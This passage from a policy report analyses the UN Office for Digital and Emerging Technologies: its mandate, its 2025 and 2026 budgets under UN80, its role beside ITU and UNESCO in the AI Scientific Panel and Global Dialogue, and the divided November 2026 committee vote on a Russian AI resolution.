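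The Assembly's resolution also left out a requirement to report to member states every quarter and a steering committee with ITU, UNCTAD and UNESCO, which would have tied the office to governments and agencies. Quarterly reporting would have been hard for six people to manage, but without the committee the agencies had only the Secretariat's assurance about "horizontal facilitation".

| | Recommendation 7 | ODET as approved in December 2024 |
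|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI, with a focus on civilian uses | Digital and emerging technologies, including AI |
| Reporting line | Secretary-General | Secretary-General |
| Staffing | Small, number unspecified, with some staff on loan from UN agencies | Six regular-budget posts, all from the envoy's office |
| Funding | Unspecified | $1.543 million from the regular budget for 2025, plus any voluntary contributions |
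| Mandate | Support the proposed AI bodies, reach out to outside groups, advise the Secretary-General and coordinate the UN's work on AI | Advise UN leaders, act as a contact point, facilitate dialogue, coordinate the UN's work on technology and support the follow-up to the Compact |

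## The office's work and the dispute over the UN's role in AI, 2025 and 2026

In late 2026 ODET was still a small office under Amandeep Singh Gill, the former technology envoy, whose title is now Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UN ODET describes the same five functions that Guterres requested in 2024 and lists the office's locations as New York, Geneva and Valencia, Spain. The 2024 request covered only New York and Geneva. Adding Valencia does not give ODET the presence in the global South that some delegations wanted. It also does not meet ACABQ's call for a presence in the UN's regional economic commissions, none of which is based in Valencia.

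### The office's own AI work

ODET's most concrete AI project is its Blueprint for National AI Strategies, a method and interactive platform meant to take governments from an initial mandate to an adopted, costed AI strategy. According to UN ODET's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, the office scheduled the launch for 21 September 2026 in New York, with Lesotho as the first country to use it. Lesotho began by asking how to get computing power and infrastructure when energy and water are scarce. A government with few AI specialists may find this kind of help more useful than another conference. However, a strategy does not supply computing power, and one country's first attempt is too little evidence to judge the method.

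The launch programme also shows how much ODET works through partners. The president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, one of the two largest donors to the old envoy's office, was scheduled to give the framing remarks. The panel included an executive of the technology company G42 and a managing director of GIZ, Germany's development agency, and the moderator came from Microsoft. The programme does not list the Blueprint's funders. An office of ODET's size would probably need outside money and staff to offer it to many countries. Who pays matters because this support would bring companies with AI products to sell close to governments' planning.

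Much of ODET's other work is advice, meetings and follow-up. It does policy research for the UN's leaders, supports the Internet Governance Forum, maps how the Compact is being carried out and tracks who has endorsed it. It also helps run the Digital Cooperation Fund, which it describes as an opportunity for UN entities to plan joint programmes.

### The budget under UN80

In December 2024, ACABQ advised against ten new posts and asked for the office's resources and structure to be reassessed in the next budget. Officials returned to the question of posts in the first budget proposal for 2026, seeking additional resources for ODET as part of the United Nations' spending on innovation and digital transformation. Guterres then had to cut that proposal under UN80, the reform and cost-cutting programme he had launched in March 2025. The figures below come from the United Nations' *Revised estimates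 relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025).

| | Approved for 2025 | First proposal for 2026 | Revised proposal for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Cost of posts | $1,290,900 | $1,617,800 | $1,492,000 |
| Consultants | $105,900 | $40,200 | $0 |
| Staff travel | $133,100 | $133,100 | $38,100 |
| Total, including other items | $1,623,200 | $1,898,500 | $1,611,800 |

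(The 2025 total is about $80,000 more than the Assembly provided in December 2024, probably because the UN later adjusted its budget for prices and exchange rates.)

The first proposal would have added three professional posts, two at the experienced P-4 grade and one at P-3. Posts at those grades were among the ten that ACABQ had turned down. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* lists all ten. Officials did not ask again for a director. Guterres's revised proposal kept the three new posts but lowered the P-3 to a junior grade. It also abolished the office's only administrative support post, leaving the remaining staff to share that work.

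ODET thus did better than most of the Secretariat. Guterres proposed a regular budget 15.1 per cent smaller than in 2025, with 18.8 per cent fewer posts, while ODET's budget would fall by only 0.7 per cent and its staff would grow from six to eight. He dropped a planned office for a Special Envoy for Future Generations, which would have had five posts. But to pay for the extra staff, ODET would give up nearly three-quarters of its travel money and all of its money for consultants. Officials expected it to hold fewer substantive meetings, and to hold them online where it could. This would make its work harder, because the office cannot give orders and has to persuade people.

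The reassessment was less thorough than the one ACABQ had asked for. The ODET section of the revised estimates justifies the cuts but does not map the UN's existing coordination groups or mention the regional commissions. It lists the posts by grade, not by task, so it does not show whether the Geneva coordination unit, which had only a team leader after the 2024 cuts, would get more people.

All of these figures were proposals. The Assembly adopted the 2026 budget without a vote on 30 December 2025, according to IISD. IDPC's *UN80 reform* (2026) reports that the Assembly largely followed ACABQ, which had endorsed Guterres's cuts and added to them. ODET therefore probably received at most eight posts. The UN's controller said that the organization would lose 2,900 positions from 1 January 2026, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026*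 (2025). Donors may have made up some of ODET's losses, but its public description of itself gives no figures for voluntary contributions.

### Who runs the Panel and the Dialogue

Under Recommendation 7, an AI office would mainly have supported the new UN bodies on AI. In August 2025, governments agreed the terms of the two bodies they created, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but did not give ODET the job of supporting them.

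The decision is in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which member states adopted by consensus. They asked the Secretary-General to arrange Secretariat support for both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the capacities of the whole UN system. The only group they named was the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, which ITU and UNESCO lead and which, according to ITU, has more than 50 UN entities as members. The resolution does not mention ODET.

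ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's executive office formed the Dialogue's joint secretariat. ITU's press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) states that ITU and UNESCO coordinated it for the first session, and describes ODET as the office that "coordinates efforts on AI governance". Both descriptions can be true, since ODET has a general coordinating role and the two agencies ran one event, but they show how little the 2024 decision settled about who leads.

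There were practical reasons for this arrangement. Governments had offered no new money, and ODET had six regular-budget posts for all of its subjects. Governments had also decided to hold the first Dialogue in Geneva next to the AI for Good summit, which ITU was already organizing. Politically, the arrangement gave ITU and UNESCO more control than Recommendation 7 would have, because the agencies coordinated the work and the central office was only one of their partners.

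It is less clear who works for the Panel. The Assembly gave the same general instruction for the Panel and the Dialogue, but the UN's and ITU's descriptions of the joint secretariat refer only to the Dialogue. The Secretary-General was responsible for the open call for members and for recommending 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. There were more than 2,600 candidates. Neither the resolution nor ITU's account of the selection mentions a role for ODET, although the Advisory Body had intended its proposed AI office to help recruit the Panel.

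The Panel began its term in February 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Gill spoke last at the opening, after Guterres, the president of the General Assembly and the heads of ITU and UNESCO. ODET also worked with ITU and UNESCO to choose which people from developing countries would get help to attend. The only contributors to that help, in money or in kind, were the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry.

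ODET was more visible in September at its own event, Digital Cooperation Day, which had sections on science, policy and capacity. The programme had a member of the Panel speaking in the science section and a co-chair of the Dialogue in the policy section. The office could therefore bring the two new bodies together in New York, even though it did not run the Dialogue and had no formal role in the Panel.

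### What became of the other four proposals

The Advisory Body wanted its AI office to support four other initiatives. By late 2026, only the capacity network had come close to the original proposal.

| Proposal | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Standards exchange | Not among the initiatives announced at the Dialogue; ITU continues its own work on AI standards |
| Capacity network | Guterres announced a UN-supported Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building in July 2026 |
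| Global fund | Guterres reported on voluntary financing options in 2025 and was still pressing for a fund in July 2026 |
| Data framework | Not among the initiatives announced at the Dialogue; the Compact had left data governance to a separate working group, which UNCTAD supports |

The United Nations page that records the announcement of the network lists no host, budget or starting date, which makes the announcement weaker evidence than it looks. The UN also opened an online Partnerships Hub in May 2026, which collected more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives in time for the Dialogue. The hub is a useful register of what others are doing, but posting a commitment is voluntary and does not put money into a common fund.

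The lack of a fund matters most to poorer countries. According to ITU, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first during the consultations before the Dialogue, while most other groups put safety first. Governments have nonetheless left the financing to donors.

### The vote of November 2026

Governments had agreed on the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus in 2025, but they divided in 2026 over a Russian draft resolution about both. Late on 24 November, New York time, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on the UN's press release of 25 November. Two Russian outlets give 42 abstentions, Коммерсантъ in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) and Век in *Российская резолюция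 об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026). The UN's count is the safer one. The difference does not change the result, because abstentions do not count towards the majority. On the UN's count, fewer than half of the 183 delegations that took part supported the text.

Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft with Russia. According to EconoTimes, the text endorses the UN as a place where governments can discuss how civilian AI might help development, and deals with support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said the draft was meant to give developing countries more access to AI and to prevent a small group of companies and states from monopolizing it. He accused Western governments of using procedural tricks to delay decisions on sharing technology. In the committee, Russia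 denied that the text created duplicate processes.

The draft commits to respecting and protecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, so governments were not divided simply by whether they wanted such language. Russia's position can also be reconciled with its earlier conduct. In September 2024 it tried to amend the Pact for the Future to rule out UN intervention in countries' domestic affairs. A resolution about access to technology and meetings between governments does not threaten that principle, whereas a UN body with powers to inspect AI systems would.

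The opponents gave several different reasons:

- The United States objected to the content, which it said favoured particular technologies and approaches when the text should have treated them equally.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed the substance.
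- Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.
- The United Kingdom said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.

Ireland was probably referring to the review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027. If so, the EU's complaint was about timing and who sets the agenda, and a government could hold that view while supporting both the Panel and the Dialogue. The American objection went further, but it was also to Russia's draft, and it was narrower than the US government's 2024 objection to any new UN mechanisms on AI. A vote against the draft is therefore poor evidence that a government wants the UN to stay out of AI.

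The vote also did not split neatly between rich and poor countries. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting the rules for it. But Paraguay voted against the draft, along with Japan, Norway and Switzerland. Mexico voted in favour but wanted governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant did not list China among the sponsors, and EconoTimes reported no Chinese statement.

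Zambia, which had co-led the Compact negotiations with Sweden, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue. A government that cannot afford to send an expert benefits less from an equal seat there. Zambia's complaint stems from the 2025 resolution, in which governments gave the two bodies no new funds and encouraged donors to pay for travel.

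In 2024 critics had accused UN headquarters of a power grab, but two years later the governments in the Second Committee were arguing about the wording, timing and funding of a resolution on AI. None of the reported statements mentioned ODET, and the vote, with 79 in favour and 57 against, was not about the office or its expansion.

The loss of consensus could still affect ODET through the budget. The Second Committee can approve a text by majority, but the resulting resolution is only a recommendation. The Fifth Committee customarily agrees the UN's budget by consensus, which gives a determined minority far more influence over new posts. A coalition of 79 governments that wants the UN to do more on AI may therefore be unable to secure the staff this would require.

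### The decisions ahead

The General Assembly is due to consider Russia's draft in plenary in December 2026. It also has to settle the 2027 budget, which will determine whether ODET keeps the posts it gained under UN80. The Assembly took its budget decisions in the last week of December in each of the previous two years.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. The next Secretary-General can then replace Gill and decide how much of the UN's AI work to keep close to headquarters, within what the Assembly has approved.

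The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. ODET, ITU, UNESCO and the Secretary-General's office will again support it, but the United Nations describes ITU and UNESCO as coordinators of the 2026 session only. ODET may have a larger role in 2027 because the meeting will be at headquarters.

The co-chairs will also have a harder task than their predecessors, who ended the first Dialogue with a summary they wrote themselves. Because governments did not negotiate that summary, it carries less political weight, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out. The 2027 co-chairs must hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will go into the high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly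 session that opens in September 2027.

Governments may also decide at that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. ODET does not need the same renewal, because the Assembly set no end date for it. But most of its AI mandate comes from the Compact, and governments could use the review either to give it a clearer role in supporting the two bodies or to leave that work with ITU and UNESCO.
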